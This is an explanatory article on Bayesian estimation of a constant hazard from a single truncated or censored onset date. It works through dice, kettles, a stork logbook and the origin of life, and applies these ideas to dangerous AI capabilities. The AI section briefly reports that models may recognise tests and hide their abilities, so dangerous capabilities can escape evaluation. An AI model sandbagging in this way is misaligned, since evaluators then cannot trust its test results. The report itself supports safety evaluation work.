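# Estimating a constant hazard from one arrival date, and what it says about when dangerous AI capabilities arrive

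## Hazards, waiting times and incomplete observation

Estimating a hazard from one arrival date means working out how likely an event was in any given year from the fact that it happened once, at a known time, within a limited period of observation. This statistical problem has become a practical one for artificial intelligence. Once an AI system has shown an ability that could do serious damage, the date gives people preparing for the next such ability at least one fact about the pace of events. If the ability appeared three years after people began to look for it, should those preparing expect another in about three years?

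The clock is the unit used to measure the wait, usually calendar years, together with a starting point. The onset time, t, is the wait from that starting point to the first occurrence of the event. The observation window, T, is the period within which an onset could have been noticed or entered the sample.

### A constant hazard

Take someone who rolls a die once a day until a six comes up. On any day when the six has not yet appeared, the chance that it appears next is one in six. Statisticians call this chance the hazard: the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. (Writers on AI risk also use the word in another sense. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. The statistical term carries no such suggestion, and winning a lottery has a hazard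 too.)

If p is the hazard per period, the first six comes on day k with probability p(1−p)^(k−1), because the roller must fail k−1 times and then succeed. With p = 1/6, this geometric distribution gives 16.7% for the first day, 13.9% for the second and 11.6% for the third. The average wait is 1/p, or six days, but slightly more than half of all rollers finish by day four, and 11% still have no six after twelve days. The first day is always the most probable single day, however small p is, so an early arrival is weaker evidence of a high hazard than one might think.

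Many events can happen at any moment, not only at a daily roll of a die. Joyce (2014), in *A short introduction to Bayesian statistics, part III*, describes the continuous version, the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per unit of time. It follows from the die example if each year is divided into n slices, each with a chance λ/n of the event. The chance of getting through t years without the event is then (1−λ/n)^(nt), which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices shrink. The waiting time has an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λt) and mean 1/λ. For rare events, the yearly rate is close to the probability of at least one event in a year, so a rate of 0.1 per year gives a probability of 9.5%. The gap widens as the rate rises, and a rate of 2 per year gives a probability of 86%.

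Both distributions are memoryless, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change the chances from here on. Someone who has failed ten rolls has the same chances as someone rolling for the first time. For the exponential, the probability of waiting at least another t years after s years without an arrival is e^(−λ(s+t)) divided by e^(−λs), which equals e^(−λt) and doesn't depend on s.

Memorylessness means that the die's hazard stays constant, but a person's estimate of that hazard can still change. If the roller does not know how many sides the die has, ten failures are a reason to suspect that it has many, and so to expect a longer remaining wait than they did at the start.

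A hazard may not be constant. Human death rates rise with age, and the hazard of a technical breakthrough probably rises as a field gains money and people. A hazard that rises per calendar year may be roughly constant per researcher-year or per unit of computing power. But a single arrival date can't show whether the hazard was constant, because an arrival at time t is compatible with a constant hazard, a rising one, or one that was zero until the day before.

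### From a date to a hazard

Now suppose the hazard is constant but its size is unknown. A bag holds five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. A friend draws one without showing it, rolls it once a day until a 1 comes up, and reports that this happened on day three. Which die was it?

Before the report, each die has a probability of 20%. These probabilities form the prior, the distribution over possible hazards before taking the data into account. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given hazard, here p(1−p)² for a die with hazard p. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the distribution after taking the data into account.

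| Sides | Hazard per day | Prior | Likelihood of a first 1 on day three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 20% | 14.1% | 30% |
| 6 | 1/6 | 20% | 11.6% | 25% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 20% | 9.6% | 20% |
| 12 | 1/12 | 20% | 7.0% | 15% |
| 20 | 1/20 | 20% | 4.5% | 10% |

The likelihoods do not add up to one, and need not, because each belongs to a different hypothesis. The ratio of two likelihoods, called a Bayes factor, measures how strongly the report favours one hypothesis over the other. The report is about three times as probable under the four-sided die as under the twenty-sided one, which is a modest ratio for two hazards that differ fivefold.

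A posterior bound is a value that the hazard exceeds, or stays below, with a stated probability. In the table, the hazard is at least 1/12 with a probability of 90%. The bound depends on the dice in the bag as well as on the friend's rolls. If the bag had held nine twenty-sided dice and one of each other kind, the same report would lower the probability of a twenty-sided die from 69% to only 49%, and the probability that the hazard is at least 1/12 would be 51%.

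Critics of Bayesian methods object that such priors are subjective. The physicist David MacKay agrees in *Bayesian Inference* that they are, but replies that nobody can infer anything without assumptions, and that explicit assumptions are easier to criticise. He adds that a probability distribution over a hazard represents someone's uncertainty about it and does not mean that the hazard itself varies.

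For a continuous rate, the prior is a curve. The simplest one Joyce tries is e^(−λ). After one event in t years, the posterior is proportional to λe^(−λ(t+1)), with an average of 2/(t+1), so an arrival at three years gives an estimate of 0.5 per year. Joyce also offers a prior for someone with no information, equivalent to having seen no events in no time. It gives an average of 1/t, which is the intuitive answer of one event every three years. This estimate is very uncertain, since the middle 90% of the posterior runs from about one event in 58 years to one a year. The calculation also assumes that the observer would have waited as long as it took for the event to arrive.

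### Censored waits and truncated ones

Observation often ends before the event occurs. The conclusions we can draw then depend on how the cases with no event were handled. Two situations look alike here but require different calculations.

A manufacturer runs 1,000 kettles on a test bench for two years. Engineers record the date each kettle fails, and note that any kettle still working at the end lasted more than two years. These surviving kettles are censored, meaning that they are in the sample but their waiting times are known only to exceed some length. A second manufacturer learns about failures only from claims under a two-year warranty. An analyst who has those claims but not the sales figures has truncated data, because kettles that didn't fail within the two years are missing from the data entirely. Stan's *Truncated or Censored Data*, part of the manual for a statistical programming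 language, explains that the number of hidden values is known with censoring but not with truncation.

Suppose the true hazard is 0.1 per year in both factories. On the bench, about 181 kettles fail, after 0.97 years on average, and 819 survive. Together they run for about 1,813 kettle-years, and dividing 181 failures by 1,813 gives the correct hazard of 0.1. The warranty analyst sees failures with the same average of 0.97 years, treats them as ordinary complete waits, and estimates a hazard of just over one per year, which is ten times too high. If the kettles were ten times as durable, the average claim would come only eleven days later, a difference too small to detect from a few claims.

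The remedy is to use a likelihood that matches how the data were observed. A wait censored at time t contributes the probability of lasting at least that long, e^(−λt). A truncated wait contributes its density conditional on the event falling inside the observation window, which is the ordinary density divided by the probability of falling there, as explained in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of extreme human lifespans.

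Epidemiologists faced the same problem in early 2020. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it by showing the same set of infections recorded in two ways. If patients enter the records when they are infected, and doctors then wait for symptoms, any wait that hasn't ended is censored. If patients enter the records because symptoms have appeared, the data are truncated, and people with long incubation periods are missing. In one analysis the paper cites, the average incubation period of COVID-19 was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with it. A 10-day quarantine would seem to catch 99% of cases under the uncorrected estimate, but the corrected estimate called for 14 days.

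Even after correction, right-truncated data alone cannot show what share of waits is longer than the longest one the sampling allows, as Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) point out in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. They consider people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that sample only by dying within five days. The same sample would fit a population in which every wait ends inside the window and one in which only one in a thousand does. A model with a fixed shape, such as a constant hazard, will produce a figure for the missing share, but only by extrapolating beyond the window, and a good fit inside the window does not test that extrapolation.

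Whether a sample of AI abilities is biased depends on how the abilities came to be studied. If people discuss an ability because it has arrived, the sample leaves out abilities that have not arrived. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way a case came to be observed depends on its outcome. If someone named an ability beforehand and then watched for it, its absence so far also counts as data.

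### When a dangerous capability arrives

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or giving real help towards a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind and eleven other institutions, gave offensive cyber skills and strong manipulation as examples, and argued that developers must be able to test for them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems have already overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that new cyber abilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They are also concerned with abilities that undermine human control, such as a model's ability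 to recognise a test and hide what it can do.

A capability comes in degrees, so its onset is less clear-cut than rolling a six on a die, and somebody has to choose a threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines thresholds at which misuse could occur and ties them to scores on capability tests. Changing the threshold changes the onset date. If scores rise steadily towards the threshold, one could have roughly forecast when they would cross it, and a constant hazard describes the wait poorly.

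Even with the line fixed, "the date it arrived" can refer to several events. The ability exists from the first day some system could do the task if a user prompted it the right way. A demonstration comes when someone gets a system to do the task and records the result. Harm comes when someone uses the ability against a victim. Existence must come first, but the other two can follow in either order, since a criminal may find an ability before any tester does.

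Nobody directly observes the day an ability first exists. At best, that day can be placed between the last test that failed to find the ability and the first that found it, which makes the date interval-censored. The start of the interval is uncertain, because a failed test may only mean that the testers failed to elicit the ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also reports that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The release dates of those models mark only a failure to rule out the ability, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration of it.

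The hazards of these events also have different causes. Demonstrations depend on how many people are testing and how hard they try. A first harm requires a willing attacker with access to the system, and it enters the record only if someone detects the attack and makes it public. The date of the first AI-run cyberattack, for instance, depends on an attacker's decisions as well as the state of the technology. A forecast of when the next ability will exist, if based on a rate estimated from harms, therefore has to allow for a lag of unknown length between the ability and the harm.

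## A worked example: one arrival two years into a twenty-year window

A birdwatching club keeps a logbook for the first twenty years of a new lake. A visitor later reads in it that a black stork, a rare bird in the area, first landed exactly two years after the lake opened, and wants to estimate the yearly chance of a stork arriving. The onset time is t = 2 years and the observation window is T = 20 years. The sample is truncated because, if no stork had come in those twenty years, the logbook would have no entry for storks and the visitor would not have asked about them.

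Suppose the hazard was a constant λ per year, although storks would more plausibly arrive at a rising rate while the lake's reeds were still growing. We can express the hazard as λT, the average number of arrivals it would produce over the whole window. A λT of 1 means 0.05 arrivals per year, or one every twenty years on average, and a λT of 10 means one every two years.

### The likelihood of an onset inside the window

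For a truncated wait, the likelihood is the ordinary density, λe^(−λt), divided by the chance of an arrival at some point in the window, 1 − e^(−λT):

L(λ) = λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

Brewer (2008) derives the same formula in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* by cutting off the exponential distribution at the end of the window and rescaling the rest.

When the hazard λ is tiny, the numerator is close to λ and the denominator is close to λT, so λ cancels and the likelihood tends to 1/T. It doesn't tend to zero, even though a very rare bird is unlikely to turn up after two years, because the formula divides by the probability that the bird arrives at all within the twenty years. Among the few lakes that such a bird does visit in that time, it is equally likely to come on any day. Brewer notes that a moderately long expected wait and an enormous one therefore give the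 same prediction about the onset time.

The table gives figures for six hazards. Its last column divides each likelihood by 1/T, the value for a vanishing hazard.

| Hazard per year | λT | Chance of any arrival in 20 years | Average onset, if inside the window | Relative likelihood of an onset at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10.0 years | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8 years | 1.04 |
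| 0.05 | 1 | 63% | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 10 | over 99.9% | 2.0 years | 3.68 |
| 2.5 | 50 | over 99.9% | 0.4 years | 0.34 |
| 5 | 100 | over 99.9% | 0.2 years | 0.005 |

The hazard differs by a factor of 100 between the top two rows, but the likelihood differs by 4%. Between the bottom two rows, the hazard differs by a factor of two and the likelihood by a factor of about 75.

Some logbooks give only the year of a sighting. If the bird first came in year k out of n, and p is the chance per year, the likelihood is

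p(1−p)^(k−1) / (1 − (1−p)^n)

When p is small, the denominator is close to np, so this version tends to 1/n. It also shows, without calculus, that if an arrival happens despite a small p, it is about as likely to come in the second year as in the nineteenth.

### The midpoint rule

Judging from the table, the hazard that best fits an arrival at two years is about 0.5 per year, or 1/t. If the arrival comes in the second half of the window, the best-fitting hazard is zero.

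The proof uses the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood, which is positive where a higher hazard would fit better and negative where it would fit worse. Differentiating ln L gives

slope = 1/λ − T/(e^(λT) − 1) − t

The first two terms add up to the average onset among arrivals inside the window, which is the quantity in the fourth column of the table. If we write m(λ) for this average, the slope is m(λ) − t.

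When λ is close to zero, e^(λT) − 1 is close to λT(1 + λT/2), so T/(e^(λT) − 1) is close to 1/λ − T/2. The 1/λ terms cancel, and m(λ) tends to T/2. The slope at zero hazard is therefore T/2 − t.

As λ grows, m(λ) falls. Its derivative is negative if λT is less than e^(λT/2) − e^(−λT/2). This is true for every positive hazard, because the series for that difference begins with λT + (λT)³/24 and all its later terms are positive.

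For very large λ, m(λ) tends to zero, and the slope to −t.

If the onset is in the first half of the window, the slope starts above zero, falls steadily and ends below zero, so it crosses zero once, at the best-fitting hazard. If the onset is at the midpoint or later, the slope is never positive, and every reduction in the hazard improves the fit. This is because the best-fitting hazard is the one whose average onset equals the observed onset, and no constant hazard has an average onset later than the middle of the window. In the per-period version, the slope at zero is (n+1)/2 − k, so in a twenty-year logbook every reduction in the hazard improves the fit if the first sighting is in year eleven or later.

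Strictly speaking, no best-fitting hazard exists in these cases, because a hazard of exactly zero could never have produced a stork. Statisticians have known this since 1955, when Deemer and Votaw studied the problem for bombing accuracy and life testing in *Estimation of Parameters of Truncated or Censored Exponential Distributions*. Hegde (1986) reports in *Estimation in Truncated Exponential Family of Distributions* that one of their examples came from gun-camera missions where the camera had a restricted angle of view. The same rule holds for several arrivals, with their average onset in place of t. Komori and Hirose prove this rule in *Parameter Estimation Based on Grouped or Continuous Data for Truncated Exponential Distributions* for windows of different lengths and for data that record only the interval in which each failure occurred.

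A best fit of zero is weak evidence that the hazard is close to zero. A bird with λT = 1 has a 63% chance of visiting during the window, but when it does, its first visit falls in the second half 38% of the time, and the rule then puts the hazard at zero. More data help slowly. Komori and Hirose simulated products shipped in two batches, and between 22% and 25% of their samples of ten exact failure times had no best-fitting hazard above zero. With forty failures the share was still 7% or 8%. Suich and Rutemiller (1982) found that when the window is very short compared with the typical wait, the best fit is often zero even in large samples, and they proposed other estimators for that reason. The kettles returned under a two-year warranty in the previous section had an average failure time of 0.97 years, just below the midpoint of one year, so a few later failures would have moved the best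 estimate to zero.

### How strongly the date can favour a high hazard

An onset at two years falls in the first tenth of the window, so a fairly high hazard fits better than a tiny one, but the advantage is small. The likelihood peaks at a hazard of about 0.5 per year, where it is about 3.7 times its value for a vanishing hazard. The Bayes factor favouring any higher hazard over a vanishing one is therefore at most about 3.7.

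For early arrivals, the maximum ratio is roughly 0.37 × T/t. The best-fitting hazard is about 1/t, which gives a likelihood of about 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. Dividing that likelihood by 1/T gives the ratio.

| Position in the window (t/T) | Onset in a 20-year window | Best-fitting hazard per year | Most the date can favour it over a vanishing hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 weeks | 5 | 37 to 1 |
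| 0.1 | 2 years | 0.5 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 years | 0.13 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 or more | 10 years or later | none above zero | 1 to 1 |

*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) cites a convention that counts a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence and above 100 as decisive. For a Bayes factor of 10, the stork would have had to land within about the first nine months, and for 100, within the first four weeks.

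Even 3.7 to 1 overstates the evidence for a high hazard, because it compares a vanishing hazard with the value chosen afterwards to fit best. Suppose a local expert had said beforehand that storks visit such lakes about once a year. The date favours that rate over extreme rarity by 2.7 to 1. If the expert had said twice a year, the date would slightly favour extreme rarity. The likelihood of a vague hypothesis, such as "somewhere between one a decade and ten a year", is only the average of the likelihoods across its range, weighted by the probability it gives each rate.

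There is no such limit on the evidence against high hazards, because the higher the hazard, the less likely the bird is to stay away for two years. The date favours a hazard approaching zero over one of five a year by 220 to 1, and over one of ten a year by more than two million to one.

The ceiling also depends on which window goes into the denominator, and that isn't always obvious. Suppose the visitor comes after twelve years, while the club intends to keep the logbook until year twenty. Papers on the origin of life have used both kinds of window, one ending at the present and one ending when the opportunity closes. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that the two are compatible, because the twenty-year likelihood is a product of two parts:

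(1 − e^(−12λ)) / (1 − e^(−20λ)) × λe^(−2λ) / (1 − e^(−12λ))

The left part is the probability that a stork that arrives within twenty years arrives by year twelve. The right part is the likelihood of the exact date under a twelve-year window. If a stork in year fifteen would have led somebody to ask the same question at a later visit, then the actual arrival by year twelve is evidence about the hazard, and the twenty-year window is correct. If the visitor's prior already accounts for the arrival by year twelve, only the right part remains, and the maximum ratio is 2.2 to 1 instead of 3.7 to 1.

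### Bounds on the hazard

One can bound the hazard without a prior by rejecting hazards that would make the observed date surprising. If the hazard λ were above 1.5 per year, the first stork would take two years or longer to arrive less than 5% of the time, so one can reject those hazards at the usual 5% level. The same test gives no lower bound. As λ shrinks, the chance that the arrival falls in the first two years, given that it falls within the twenty, decreases toward 10%, so it never reaches 5%.

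With a prior, the visitor can calculate a lower bound that the hazard exceeds with 95% posterior probability and an upper bound that it exceeds with 5%. A uniform prior gives equal weight to equal intervals of λ, so the range from 1 to 2 per year counts as much as the range from 0 to 1. A log-uniform prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten and needs a floor, the lowest hazard it allows. Neither prior needs an upper limit here, because the likelihood falls fast at high hazards.

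| Prior | Lower bound on λT | Upper bound on λT | Probability that λT is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in λ | 3.0 | 47 | 1% |
| Log-uniform, floor on λT of 10^−3 | 0.0023 | 25 | 44% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 10^−6 | 3.3 × 10^−6 | 21 | 60% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 10^−9 | 4.6 × 10^−9 | 19 | 69% |

The upper bounds run from 19 to 47, or about 0.9 to 2.4 storks a year, even though the priors are very different. The lower bounds range over nearly nine orders of magnitude. Under the uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that storks come more often than once in seven years. Under the three log-uniform priors, the same bound is once in about 8,700 years, once in 6 million years and once in 4.3 billion years. Each of these three bounds is only two to five times the prior's floor, so it mostly reflects the floor the visitor chose.

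In the log-uniform rows, the posterior gives each factor of ten in the hazard below λT = 1 about 2.3 units of weight, because the likelihood is almost flat there. Hazards above λT = 1 receive 9.4 units in total. With a floor of 10^−3, the three factors of ten below 1 receive 7.3 units, including a little extra near the top where the likelihood starts to rise, which is 44% of the total of 16.8. Lowering the floor to 10^−6 adds another 6.9 units below 1 and leaves the weight above 1 unchanged. The date bounds the hazard only from above and the lower bound comes from the prior, so a low enough floor can bring the probability that λT is below 1 as close to certainty as one likes.

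If the hazard has no lower limit, the weight on low hazards is infinite. Brewer points out that the posterior then can't add up to one and that no bounds exist. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) argues that such a posterior is still useful. In its example, someone with an unlimited log-uniform prior watches for an event and sees none. They come to believe less in high rates, while their relative belief in different low rates barely changes, and the total remains infinite until they have observed for longer. The visitor in the stork example is in a similar position. They can say that a hazard of 0.5 a year has become 3.7 times more credible relative to a hazard of a millionth a year, but they can't say how probable it is that the hazard exceeds any given value.

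Kipping objects to the log-uniform prior because nobody can choose its floor objectively, and suggests putting a prior on f, the chance of at least one arrival in the window. A uniform prior on f treats a 10% chance and a 90% chance as equally credible, and is equivalent to a prior of Te^(−λT) on the hazard λ. Kipping's preferred prior puts more weight on values of f near zero and one, and is equivalent to a prior of T/(π√(e^(λT) − 1)) on λ. Both priors integrate to one without a floor. For the stork, the uniform prior gives bounds on λT of 0.073 and 3.7, and the preferred prior gives 0.015 and 6.7.

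These priors remove the arbitrary floor but add assumptions of their own. Both upper bounds are below 10, the value of λT that fits the date best. The uniform-in-f prior gives λT less than one chance in 20,000 of exceeding 10, because hazards that high make an arrival in the window almost certain and so cover only a tiny range of f. The upper bound here comes mostly from the prior rather than the date. Both priors also depend on the length of the window. If the club had planned a forty-year logbook, the same rule would have started from hazards half as large, even with no change in the storks' behavior.

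The way the case was chosen can give a better reason for a particular floor. Say a hundred equally rare species might have visited the lake, and the visitor picked one at random from those that did. The fact that at least one species came is also evidence about λ, and its probability is 1 − e^(−100λT). Brewer and colleagues derive a factor of this form for the number of habitable planets in the universe. Multiplying the truncated likelihood by this factor gives less weight to hazards so low that probably none of the hundred species would have come. Even a log-uniform prior with no floor then gives proper bounds, of 0.0093 and 26. With a single candidate, the factor cancels the denominator of the truncated likelihood, leaving the ordinary density λe^(−λt), and the bounds become 0.51 and 30. The lower bound therefore depends heavily on how many other birds could have prompted the same question,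 which the logbook doesn't record.

### When only a latest date is available

So far the visitor has known the day the stork first landed. Often people know only that an event had happened by a certain time. Imagine that nobody kept watch at first, and that the earliest evidence is a photograph of a stork taken at the two-year mark. Storks may have been coming for months or since the first morning. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, obtain the likelihood for this situation by adding up the truncated density over every onset from zero to t:

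(1 − e^(−λt)) / (1 − e^(−λT))

As the hazard approaches zero, this approaches t/T, which is 0.1 here. It rises with the hazard and levels off at 1, because if storks came every day, one would certainly have come within two years. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2012) used this form for the origin of life.

The maximum ratio is now T/t, or 10 to 1, compared with 3.7 to 1 for an exact date. It is higher because the photograph cannot rule out very high hazards, as an exact onset at two years would. Since the likelihood is flat at both ends, it bounds the hazard neither from above nor from below, and a log-uniform prior needs a ceiling as well as a floor. With a floor on λT of 10^−3, the upper bound is about 750 for a ceiling of 1,000 and about 530,000 for a ceiling of a million. Chen and Kipping describe evidence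 of this kind as giving only a lower limit on the rate, but the lower limit also depends on the prior. With the ceiling at 1,000, it is 0.019 for a floor of 10^−3 and about 4 × 10^−8 for a floor of 10^−9.

One reliable observation that the event had not yet happened restores the upper bound. If a careful survey at the one-year mark found no stork, the onset lies between years one and two, and the likelihood becomes (e^(−λ) − e^(−2λ))/(1 − e^(−20λ)). This falls towards zero at high hazards, because the stork would have arrived before the survey. Under a log-uniform prior with a floor of 10^−3, the upper bound on λT is 38, compared with 25 when the exact date is known. For an AI capability, the equivalent of the survey is an earlier test that the system failed, and the upper bound depends on how reliable that test was.

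### Forecasting a second arrival

Truncation was appropriate because the visitor would never have asked about a bird that didn't come. But for a club member who wrote "black stork" on a list before the lake opened and would have waited as long as it took, the arrival itself is informative, and the likelihood is the untruncated λe^(−λt). This goes to zero as the hazard does, so even the log-uniform prior needs no floor on λ.

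The chance that the member waits more than s years for another such event is e^(−λs) if the hazard λ is known, and the average of e^(−λs) over the posterior if it is not. The log-uniform prior is proportional to 1/λ, which cancels the λ in the likelihood, so the posterior is te^(−λt) and the average is t/(t+s). A uniform prior leaves the λ in place, so the posterior is t²λe^(−λt) and the average is (t/(t+s))². *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) also considers a third prior, proportional to 1/√λ, which lies between these two and gives an exponent of 3/2.

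| Chance of no further arrival within | Log-uniform prior | 1/√λ prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 10 years | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| 20 years | 9% | 3% | 1% |

Under the log-uniform prior, the next wait has an even chance of being longer than the last one. The middle 90% of the forecast runs from 38 days to 38 years, and the average wait is infinite because there is a small chance that the hazard is very low and the wait very long. Under the uniform prior, the median wait is ten months and the average is two years.

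*Survival Times and Probabilities*, an essay about how much longer a web service will last, also uses the formula t/(t+s). It starts from a uniform prior and a service that has survived for time t, which has probability e^(−λt), so the posterior is proportional to e^(−λt). The posterior after one arrival is the same, because the 1/λ prior cancels the λ in the likelihood λe^(−λt). The same forecast can therefore follow from one arrival or from none, depending on the prior.

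The same forecast for the visitor, whose stork observation is truncated, again depends on the prior's floor. Under log-uniform priors with floors on λT of 10^−3, 10^−6 and 10^−9, the chance of no second arrival in the next twenty years is 40%, 58% and 67% respectively. The member who named the stork in advance puts it at 9%. Both know the same arrival date, and the only difference is that the member would have been counting even if the stork had not come.

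All these forecasts concern a second event, because the first stork has already landed. The first arrival date helps predict the next one only if both events share the same hazard, which is an additional assumption. It might fail even for storks, since the first pair may nest and attract others, or a disturbance may drive them off. A forecaster has to consider such changes in the hazard. Kipping allows that the rate at which life arises may have changed once life existed, but can ignore this because that analysis concerns only the first success.

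The assumption of a shared hazard is even more doubtful when the second event is of a different kind, such as the first visit of another species on the member's list. If the other species is ten times rarer than the stork, the chance that it stays away for the next twenty years is 50% under the log-uniform prior, instead of 9% under a shared hazard. If the member has been watching for both birds since the lake opened, the other species' two-year absence also counts, as a censored wait. If the two birds do share a hazard, the posterior is then proportional to e^(−4λ), the chance of no arrival within s years is 4/(4+s), and the median remaining wait is four years, twice as long as the stork's date alone would suggest.

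## The origin of life on Earth

Life appeared on Earth within a billion years of the first oceans, and possibly within 200 million. Nobody knows how it arose from non-living chemistry, a process called abiogenesis, and nobody has found life anywhere else. Life's early start on Earth is therefore one of the few pieces of evidence about how easily life begins, and astronomers and statisticians have argued since 2002 about how strong that evidence is.

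The onset time is the time from when Earth became habitable until life appeared. The hazard λ is the rate, per billion years, at which life arises on a planet like the early Earth. The models assume this rate is constant until life first appears, although abiogenesis was probably a long chain of reactions rather than a single event. The sample is truncated because nobody could ask the question on a planet where life never began.

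### An early win in a lottery

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, compared Earth to a gambler in a group whose members each buy one lottery ticket a day, all with the same unknown chance of winning. The gambler is picked at random from those who won within twelve days, and turns out to have won within the first three. This suggests that the lottery has good odds, because an early win is more likely when winning is easy.

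Applying this to Earth required an estimate of how long life took to appear. Earth is 4.57 billion years old. They estimated that giant impacts kept it sterile for about the first 500 million years, and that life has existed for about 4.0 billion years. This leaves roughly 100 million years for abiogenesis, and they took 600 million years as a crude upper limit.

If a planet like Earth has a 30% chance of producing life in any 600 million years, 93% of such planets would have life by Earth's present age, and on 32% of those, life would have begun in the first 600 million years. If the chance is only 3%, 20% would have life by now, and on 14% of those, it would have begun that early. Among planets with life, an early start is therefore 2.3 times as probable under the higher chance.

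Lineweaver and Davis used this kind of comparison to conclude, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years. They considered this estimate cautious because they had to assume only that life could have taken up to twice as long to arise as it did.

### Where the 13% came from

The calculation is short enough to repeat. Let q be the chance that life arises in one 600-million-year period, and suppose that it had to arise in one of the first two. The probability that it came in the first is

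q / (1 − (1−q)²) = 1/(2−q)

This is one half if q is tiny and one if q is 1. The early start therefore can't favour one value of q over another by more than 2 to 1, which is too little to support a confident conclusion.

The confidence came from a uniform prior on q. Even without the date, this prior gives a 95% probability that life arises on more than 9.8% of planets within the two periods. Including the date raises that lower bound to 13.2%. With a log-uniform prior that has a floor of one in a million, the same date gives a 95% lower bound of about four in a million, and a 77% probability that the true share of planets is below 13%.

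Lineweaver and Davis stated the uniform prior in their appendix but described it as assuming maximum ignorance. Brewer objected that it is quite informative, because it makes q as likely to lie between 0 and 2% as between 49% and 51%. Someone who knows nothing about abiogenesis should take seriously the possibility that q is one in a million or far less. With the 200-million-year periods that Brewer used, the uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-thousand probability that the average wait for life exceeds 200 billion years.

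Brewer then repeated the analysis with a log-uniform prior, taking life to have begun 250 million years into a window of 4.3 billion. The best-fitting rate is about 6.3 times better supported than a rate close to zero. But even if life is so rare that it arose only once in the universe, it had a one-in-17 chance of starting that early on the planet where it arose, which Brewer considers only moderately lucky.

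### Observers need time

A second objection to the lottery argument is based on how long evolution takes. Earth took about four billion years to get from the first cells to humans. If evolution usually takes that long, a planet where life started late would not have produced observers by now, so any observers would find that life on their planet started early.

Lineweaver and Davis had considered this and thought it barely weakened their argument. In a shorter follow-up, *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, they argued that slow evolution doesn't select for a rapid start, because if life had started later, people would have evolved later, on an older Earth. This would be right if Earth stayed habitable forever, but the Sun is slowly brightening, and by one common estimate plants will die out in about 0.9 billion years. If evolution always takes 3.7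 billion years, life had to begin by about 2.8 billion years ago for people to evolve before then.

Spiegel and Turner built this constraint into the likelihood. In their model, life cannot begin until half a billion years after Earth formed. The window for life to begin closes when Earth stops being suitable for abiogenesis, or when too little time remains for observers to evolve by the present, whichever comes first. If evolution needs at least one billion years, the window closes 3.5 billion years after Earth formed, compared with 1.4 billion years if evolution needs 3.1 billion.

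Spiegel and Turner use the likelihood for a latest date, since fossils show only that life existed by a certain time. As with the photograph of the stork, the evidence can favour a very high rate over one near zero by a factor of at most the length of the window divided by the time within which life appeared. They calculated this ratio for four scenarios.

| Scenario | Life appeared within | Length of the window | Bayes factor for a very high rate over a vanishing one |
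|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 10 million years | 3.0 billion years | 300 |
| Optimistic | 200 million years | 3.0 billion years | 15 |
| Conservative: chemistry suitable only briefly | 800 million years | 0.9 billion years | 1.1 |
| Conservative: evolution slow | 800 million years | 0.9 billion years | 1.1 |

No direct evidence supports the 10-million-year date in the first row. In the two conservative scenarios, life had to begin within 900 million years and did so within 800 million, so we can infer almost nothing about the rate from when it began.

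They then combined the optimistic scenario with three priors, each allowing rates up to 1,000 per billion years. The first is uniform in the rate, and the second is log-uniform with a floor of 0.001 per billion years. The third is uniform in the average wait, so it gives an average wait of 1 to 2 billion years the same probability as one of 901 to 902 billion. The table shows how much the evidence changes the probability that the rate is below one per billion years.

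| Prior | Probability before the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 12% |
| Uniform in the average wait | 99.9% | 99% |

The first and third priors largely determine the answer, regardless of the fossil evidence. The fossils make much difference only under the log-uniform prior, which Spiegel and Turner consider the most appropriate for someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the rate. With the fossil evidence included, that prior still leaves a 12% chance that the rate is below one per billion years, and the chance grows as the prior's lower bound is reduced.

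These results probably overstate the evidence, because the model assumes that observers are equally likely to evolve wherever life began before the deadline. If a planet is more likely to produce observers the longer it has had life, most observers will find that life began early on their planet, whatever the rate at which life arises, so Earth's early start is weaker evidence about that rate.

### Comparing fast and slow origins

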